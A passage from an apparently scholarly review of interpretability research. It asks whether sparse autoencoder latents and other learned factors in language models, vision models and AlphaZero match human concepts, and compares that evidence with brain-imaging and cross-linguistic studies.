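A single component need not match ANIMAL or BIRD, since each one contrasts groups. The account also leaves open whether a model treats birds as a kind of animal or only as something people write about in similar ways. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) points out that most theories of this sort treat concepts as static. It contrasts them with work by Hu and colleagues, who argue that a concept consists of relations that stay stable as the context changes and demonstrated this for numbers. By that standard, a model could keep the concept SHOVEL even if "yellow" switched off half its latents, as long as a yellow shovel remained closer to a yellow spade than to a yellow bucket.

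## Searching learned factors for concepts that people can name

For any concept that people can label, researchers can test whether a dictionary contains it before asking whether the latents reflect typicality or hierarchy. They collect texts that do and don't involve basketball players, for example, and train a probe on the model's activations to tell the two groups apart. They then look for one latent, or a few, that separates the texts equally well. If the probe succeeds and the latents fail, the model has the information but the factorisation did not isolate it. If both fail, the model may lack the information, so we can't conclude anything about the factorisation.

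The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher value to a randomly chosen text with the concept than to a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

### Probes against latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder latents on 113 yes-or-no questions, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The questions included whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a tweet is happy. They took the activation at the last token of each text and found the latents whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. A logistic regression then predicted the answer from 16 or 128 of these latents. They compared this regression with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

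The latents beat the other classifiers on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. In a second comparison, the researchers chose the best method for each question on one set of texts and scored it on a second set. When latents were among the options, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, but the average score on the second set fell slightly.

A dictionary that already contains a concept should help most when training data is scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. The latents gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for latents, using one dataset and each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach, the latents did best on 19.6 per cent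 of datasets, but on only 8.7 per cent once the other classifiers could also use the whole text. Across eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, the later ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents carry less information than the activations the probe uses. If the latents predict a concept slightly less well than the probe does, that does not mean the concept is missing. A more informative result is that predictions kept improving as the researchers used more latents, which suggests that many concepts with simple names are spread over a large part of the dictionary.

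In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when a group of ReLU latents is active together on exactly that set. The region where all the latents in a group are active is always convex. If temperatures lie along a straight line, no group can pick out just the uncomfortable ones this way, because a convex region that includes freezing and scorching also includes mild. A linear probe could not pick them out either, but a weighted sum of one latent for heat and one for cold could. The latents could therefore have had an advantage over linear probes in the 113 tests, though some of the other classifiers could also handle such cases.

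### A test built from the latents' own descriptions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs a more favourable start by drawing its concepts from existing descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly matched it. It used four SAEs for Gemma 2 and took 500 concepts from each. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The test texts also included misleading examples, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

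The benchmark also measures steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a concept. A second language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
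|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two rows for latents differ greatly on detection. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept almost as well as a probe, but it often wasn't the one whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' poor results. But counting words did about as well as the best latent, so a latent could score highly on many of these concepts by responding to a few telltale words.

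The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model, where even the latents did better. The direction that best separates two sets of texts is not necessarily one that the model uses to generate text. Probes therefore show that the information is present, but they are weak evidence about how the model organises it.

### Recognising a concept and producing it

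The choice of latent also affects steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that mainly respond to the input from latents that mainly affect the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". Amplifying a latent in a later layer made the model write fluent sentences about hair, although the latent promoted different words from those that activated it.

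To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues amplify each one while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words it promotes become. They call this the output score. Few latents both responded strongly to a set of words and promoted those words. People use the same concept to recognise hair and to think or talk about it. If a model uses latents in different layers for these tasks, no single latent does everything that HAIR does for a person.

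Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the *AxBench* steering score for the 9B model from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting had scored above 1 at both layers. The original benchmark reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, but the filter accounts for only part of the improvement over those scores. At the later layer, most of the improvement was present before filtering. The filter also discards concepts whose latents steer badly, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the other methods' scores do.

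To get better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent matched a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag but rarely reached that share in other posts. Steering with these labels came close to LoRA on several forums but still fell short of prompting. Removing the output score from the selection of latents made little difference, so a latent that closely tracked a human label usually also affected what the model wrote.

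These results are better evidence than the original benchmark that latents can match human concepts. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags from each search, so their results show that some topics have good latents, not that a topic chosen in advance will have one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not reliably the best for steering. Latents whose directions are close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, as we would expect if splitting had divided one concept among several latents.

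### A task with three known variables

A narrower task allows a more exact comparison. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model does this by working out which name is repeated and leaving it out. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe each sentence by three variables: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximate the activation as a sum:

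activation ≈ overall average + recipient vector + giver vector + order vector

The vector for Mary as recipient is the average activation over all sentences in which she is the recipient, minus the overall average. In X ≈ ZD, the labels provide Z and the averages provide D. To change the recipient from Mary to John, the researchers subtract Mary's vector and add John's. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as when they insert the activation from a sentence in which John is the recipient.

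They then tried to make the same edits with an SAE by removing one latent and adding another. The standard ReLU design did much worse than the labelled dictionary. Two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly), nearly matched it. SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so learning mattered more here than in some of Korznikov and colleagues' tests with random dictionaries.

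An unsupervised factorisation can therefore isolate variables that people can name. But the successful SAEs were trained only on sentences of this one pattern, in which little except the three variables changed, and the TopK version used exactly three latents per activation. The researchers had in effect built their knowledge of the task into the data and settings. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary text did even worse than those trained on the task. The newer designs did best when the researchers could choose the latents that suited each edit, rather than those that best matched the named variables, so some useful latents evidently didn't correspond neatly to a name or an order.

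### Finding concepts nobody asked for

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that SAEs do poorly at detection and steering. They argue that both tasks start from a concept somebody has already specified, and that there are many good ways to work with such a concept. They consider SAEs more useful for finding out which concepts matter, because SAEs reduce an unlimited number of possibilities to a list that a researcher can search.

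One of their main examples is a study of news headlines that several of them had carried out. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors for whole headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

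The other main example is Anthropic's research on how Claude writes rhymes, which used a close relative of SAEs. After a first line ending in "grab it", factors for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line. That line ended in "rabbit", and interventions on the factors supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. A factor for animals in general would have been much less informative.

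Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can identify the protest headlines independently and check. This is a good reason to use SAEs, but it also means that a discovery can succeed even if the latent doesn't match the concept. A latent that responds to only half of the protest headlines could still suggest the right hypothesis. PROTEST and RABBIT are also ordinary concepts, unknown only in the sense that nobody had known they would matter, and the method works only if a person or a language model can describe each latent in words.

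### How latents get their labels

A dictionary with a million latents is too large for people to label by hand. Researchers usually give a language model some texts that strongly activate a latent and others that don't, and ask it what the first group has in common. To score the answer, they have another model mark which new texts contain the described concept, then check whether the latent is active on the same texts. Alternatively, they have a model write texts that fit the description and check whether those texts activate the latent.

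A label's score depends heavily on the comparison texts. Suppose a latent responds only to songbirds but has the label "birds". If the test uses the ten texts that activate the latent most strongly and ten random texts about other things, the label is right for all twenty. If we add ten texts about penguins and ostriches, the label is wrong for all ten, and its accuracy falls to 67 per cent.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of this kind. One latent, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent did not respond to the French phrase, and it responded less to translations into other languages than to the English. A person who speaks both English and French uses one concept for both phrases, so this latent is closer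 to an English expression than to the concept LIVING ROOM.

Labels can also be wrong when a latent identifies a concept well. Another latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A high score can also suggest the wrong label, such as "machine-written text" for a latent that mostly responds to full stops and other punctuation. That latent could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

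A unit may also need more than one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activity, sorts them into five groups and has a language model describe each group. It then tests whether newly written texts that fit a description activate the unit more than ordinary texts do. For individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives one description. Part of this difference comes from choosing the best of five, since the best of five descriptions written for other neurons still scored 0.65.

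The descriptions of SAE latents did much worse. The best of five had an average AUC of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma, and a rival method did little better. These scores seem to conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that descriptions predicted latent activity with about 90 per cent accuracy. However, the two tests use different texts, and the PRISM study's AUC formula counts ties as failures. A sparse latent is zero on most texts, so ties may be common and the scores may be too low. A label's measured accuracy clearly depends on the test used.

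Zhang and colleagues explain why searching for a concept and labelling a latent can give different answers. Suppose a latent is active for every tiger and every car. A search for TIGER will find it, because it misses no tigers. Someone who starts from the latent will describe it as responding to two unrelated things. Whether they are unrelated depends on whose concepts we use. The latent is active for a definite set of things, but English has no word for that set.

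### Factors without words

Some of these sets are probably accidents of training. Others may be useful concepts that people have not yet formed, and researchers can test this in chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players might not have.

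One study compared positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions along a worse line it had considered. It then looked for a sparse direction v that scored the preferred line at least as high each time, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and worse lines. This is more like training a probe than factorising a table, but the labels came from AlphaZero's own search, not from people.

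Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept was teachable, by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it then chose better moves in new ones. The second used singular value decomposition to test for novelty, and kept a concept only if factors from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than factors from human games did.

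Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those positions, with no names or definitions for the concepts, and afterwards tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

People may be able to understand a concept they have no word for, since they can learn at least something about it from examples. The AlphaZero study is too small to show much more. Each player saw only about a dozen positions in each stage, so the smallest gain amounts to roughly one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves. The players may have learned the intended concepts or become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

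John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that understanding AI will require new words, because existing ones divide the world in ways that may not suit a machine. They propose adding a word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the vector for that word. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these examples show that the technique works but don't show that the model has concepts people lack.

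A follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words, then put the explanations into prompts to see whether they had the same effect as the words themselves. Some did, even though their wording seemed to people to be unrelated to the behaviour. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. If they are common, a model's own description of a factor could work perfectly as an instruction and still mislead people about what the factor means.

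## Agreement between models, brains and languages

AlphaZero may have concepts that no person has. Some researchers expect such cases to be the exception, because they think the world favours certain categories and any capable learner will find them. If so, factorising a model could recover human concepts even though nobody put them there. The argument runs:

1. The world has regularities that make some categories much more useful than others.
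2. A learner that predicts enough of the world well must pick up these regularities.
3. Learners that pick up the same regularities form the same categories.
4. People and large neural networks are both learners of this kind.
5. Therefore a method that finds a network's categories will find many human concepts.

There are clearly regularities, since feathers, beaks and eggs occur together far more often than they would by chance. But the same regularities can support more than one set of categories. Animals can be grouped by ancestry or by appearance, for example, and which grouping is more useful depends on what the learner needs to predict.

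What a learner picks up also depends on its data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that training data inherit structure from the world, and that models generalise to the extent that they learn this structure. They separately conjecture that people can understand what the models learn. A language model is trained on text about far more birds than any person will see, but it has never seen one fly and has no need to eat or avoid them.

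The step from regularities to categories looks weakest. Sets A and B in the four-object table captured exactly the same regularities, but only one had a factor for animals. Even if networks form human categories, the conclusion also depends on having a method that can find them, and the instability of SAEs makes that uncertain.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls his version of the argument the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. Someone crossing a field needs to know that there is a bull in it, but not where each of the bull's hairs is. Wentworth hypothesises that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones.

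Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give mathematical conditions under which two learners must agree. A natural latent is a hidden variable in a learner's model of the world, not a latent of an SAE. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a hidden variable Λ has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose we find two feathers from the same bird, which is either a canary or a blue jay. We can always identify the species from a feather's colour, but the length varies at random. If the first feather is yellow, we expect the second to be yellow too. Once we know the species, though, the first feather gives no further information about the second, so species meets the mediation condition. It also meets the redundancy condition, because either feather is enough to identify the species. "Species plus the length of the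 first feather" fails the redundancy condition, because we can't determine the first feather's length from the second.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the feathers but use different hidden variables. If Alice's variable meets the mediation condition and Bob's meets the redundancy condition, Bob's must be a function of Alice's. Bob can work out his variable from either feather, and the two answers always match. Given Alice's variable, the feathers are independent, so Bob's two answers are too. Independent answers can always match only if neither varies, so Bob's variable is fixed once Alice's is known. If both variables meet both conditions, each is a function of the other.

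Exact natural latents are rare. If older birds have longer feathers, species alone no longer meets the mediation condition. Species and age together do meet it, but a single feather gives only a rough estimate of age. If each observation were a whole wing, the average feather length might give a good estimate, and the two conditions would nearly hold. Wentworth and Lorell note that the interesting cases are usually approximate in this way, and that some data have no natural latent at all.

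The theorem does not show that human concepts meet its conditions. BIRD may come close, since almost any part of a bird identifies it as one. It is harder to say what would correspond to the two feathers for JUSTICE. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the observations and their probabilities, but people and language models observe very different things.

The theorem also does not solve the rotation problem. Suppose two sets of tracks each reveal both the size and the ferocity of an animal. Size and ferocity together are then a natural latent, but so is the rotated pair, "formidable" and "fierce for its size", because we can calculate either pair from the other. Alice and Bob must have the same information, but they may divide it into different factors. Observations that depend on size alone, such as the depth of two footprints, would make size a natural latent on its own.

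### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for every task as the number of tasks grows, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

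To compare two networks, they find the k nearest neighbours of each item in both and calculate the average overlap:

S = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ ∩ N′ᵢ| / k

Here Nᵢ and N′ᵢ are the neighbours of item i in the two networks. If a robin's three nearest neighbours are a canary, a sparrow and a penguin in one network, and a canary, a sparrow and a bat in the other, the robin contributes 2/3.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two networks shared on average fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

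They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur together, and their dot products approach

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ ≈ log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

If orange appears in 1 per cent of all scenes but in 4 per cent of scenes that contain red, the ratio is 4. If every event had exactly one image and one description, the ratios would be the same for images and text, and so would the dot products. Huh and colleagues accept that the real world isn't like this, since no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. But the prediction worked fairly well for colours. Co-occurrence in photographs and language models' representations both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

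Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Networks with more dimensions score higher by chance on many measures of overall similarity. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, which also raises their scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the order of the items in one network and recording how high the scores still got.

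After the correction, the correlation between language models' ability and their match to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when the match was measured by linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by neighbour overlap. By chance, a single pair of layers would share only k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n items, or about 1 per cent when k is 10 and n is 1,024. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

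In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the agreement is not only local. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that both networks shared. This score also rose with model size and correlated at 0.97 with neighbour overlap across 204 pairs of models. The correlation is less surprising because the two measures partly count the same thing. The shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the total.

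You and colleagues agree that distances match less well. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ)

where d and d′ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. With τ = 0.1, a 5 per cent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.61, and the scores fell to between 35 and 39 per cent of their original values. With τ = 0.01 they fell to about 6 per cent, and the upward trend with model size weakened. This matters for typicality, which depends on distances. Two models could agree that a penguin's nearest neighbours are birds and disagree about how typical a bird it is.

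*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to, and that similarity depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not establish what a network represents. Two networks may be alike because both rely on the same accidental correlation, much as two frogs might both respond to flies and bees.

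For factorisation, the main objection is again the rotation problem. Two networks can agree on which things are similar and still use different factors, so even a perfect agreement score would not show that they shared any factor.

### Predicting brain activity

If people and models learned similar things from the same world, models should help to predict people's brain activity. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives more specific predictions from the Platonic hypothesis, for instance that larger models should match brains better. Researchers can use SAEs to investigate which parts of a model's activations produce the match.

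*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used brain scans of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, then fitted a regression from the latents to the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. GPT-4 sorted the latents by type, and two people checked a sample.

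At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, latents related to meaning predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all the latents. The same number of randomly chosen latents reached 0.198, so a large part of the predictive power did not depend on selecting latents related to meaning. All the latents together explained about 9 per cent of the variance.

Guo and colleagues then divided the meaning latents into five kinds, such as emotion and place, and compared how well each kind predicted activity in five brain regions. Based on earlier neuroscience, they expected a strong link in 10 of the 25 combinations of kind and region. For example, they expected latents about places to predict activity in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, and they did. The expected and observed patterns correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.31 when the researchers used people's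 ratings of single words instead of latents. The details need some caution because the paper reports seven statistically significant combinations, six of them expected, but lists eight, all expected.

This is fairly good evidence that some broad divisions of meaning are similar in brains and models, but not that any one latent matches a concept, since each division contains many latents.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) came closer to testing individual latents. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, and a regression selected a few latents from Gemma 2 2B to predict each voxel's activity. With a Matryoshka SAE, an average of 18 latents per voxel predicted activity about as well as the model's full activations. A JumpReLU SAE did somewhat worse.

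Some latents helped predict brain activity in nearly everyone. The researchers chose 20 voxels per person that respond strongly to abstract sentences, and the regression selected a latent for scenery in 156 of the 160, with more scenery predicting less activity. They also selected voxels, without using anatomy, whose activity followed latents about people, such as those for emotions and pronouns. In the five participants with enough of these voxels, 80 per cent of them were in an area that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23 per cent of other well-predicted voxels.

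Other successful predictors had little to do with concepts. One widely used latent tracked how many tokens a sentence contained, which depends on how many rare words the model splits into pieces. In some frontal areas, a measure of how unexpected the words were predicted activity nearly as well as the latents. A model can therefore predict brain activity partly because the same sentences are difficult for both the model and people.

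The regressions mostly selected latents from the 128 most general, which were only 0.4 per cent of the dictionary. Lepori and colleagues suggest that brains and models share broad features rather than fine ones. But a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a scan could easily miss a small group of cells that responds to robins.

Predicting a voxel's activity also doesn't determine the factors, because an ordinary regression can do just as well after the factors are rotated, as in Du and colleagues' brain comparison. A regression that selects only a few latents does depend on the axes, so a better test would be whether SAE latents predict activity with fewer factors than a rotated or random dictionary needs. Even then, this would show what information a brain region carries, not how the person uses it to sort things or draw inferences.

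### How languages divide the world

Languages provide evidence that doesn't depend on neural networks. If the world determines categories, languages that have had little contact with each other should have words for much the same ones.

Colour is the best-studied case. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to colour words and found them close to optimal. They used data on English and data from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour samples.

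On average, the languages fell only about 0.18 bits short of the best possible trade-off between accuracy and economy. Changing the weight given to accuracy produced ideal vocabularies that resembled those of real languages with few or many colour words.

A colour vocabulary can be close to optimal even if the world does not contain its categories. Wavelength varies continuously, with no boundary between blue and green. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured accuracy in a colour space based on human perception, so their optimum is specific to human vision. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so the best colour vocabulary for a bee would be different.

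Colour vocabulary also depends on what people need to talk about. Edward Gibson and colleagues reported in 2017 that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones. They also found that objects in photographs tend to have warmer colours than their backgrounds. They argue that people need better words for warm colours because they talk more about objects than backgrounds.

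Names for animals are better evidence that the world has its own divisions. The biologist Ernst Mayr found that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. But agreement about species need not extend to broader categories. The Kalam, also of New Guinea, have a category that includes bats and most birds but excludes the cassowary, a large flightless bird. This category is sensible, but a factor that matched it would not match the English concept BIRD.

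Names for human-made things vary more between languages. In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 everyday containers and to judge how similar they were. The three groups largely agreed about similarity but grouped the containers under names quite differently. The main objection, that the same similarities can go with different categories, therefore applies to people too.

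Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan made a much larger comparison in 2020, using word vectors for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Like Huh and colleagues, they compared neighbours, testing whether a word and its translations have similar words near them in the vector space. Words for numbers, quantities and family members matched best, and words for natural kinds, common actions and human-made things matched much less well. Languages matched better if their speakers lived near one another or had similar cultures.

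If shared meanings came mainly from divisions in the world itself, words for natural kinds should have matched best. However, word vectors reflect what people write about a thing as well as which things the word covers. The word for "dog" may appear near "pet" in one language and near "hunting" in another, although both words apply to the same animals. The results are therefore compatible with Mayr's.

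Languages probably share vocabulary for several reasons. Species names seem to match mainly because of how the world is, and colour words because of how human eyes work. Number and kinship words may match because most societies need to count and keep track of relatives. The convergence argument is most plausible for species, because shared colour and kinship words give little reason to expect the same concepts in a learner that has different senses or no family.

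### Models as witnesses

Agreement between models and people would be stronger evidence for the convergence argument if the models had learned independently. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into categories such as birds, jars and cousins. Two language models trained on much the same web pages provide little more evidence than one. Vision models are only slightly more independent, because people choose what to photograph and often supply the labels or captions. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

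This dependence is a problem for the claim that the world determines our concepts, but less so for recovering them. If a model has a factor for BIRD because English speakers write about birds, the factor may still match the concept those speakers use. We should then expect better results for concepts that people often put into words than for knowledge they rarely write down. The factors should also vary with the language of the training text. A model trained only on Kalam might have a factor that is high for bats and low for cassowaries.

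Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on unlabelled, uncaptioned recordings that people did not select, such as footage from automatic cameras in forests. If factors for birds, including flightless ones, appeared reliably in the model, that would support the view that the concept BIRD reflects structure in the world. If they appeared only after the researchers added captions, the concept would more likely have come from the people who wrote the captions.
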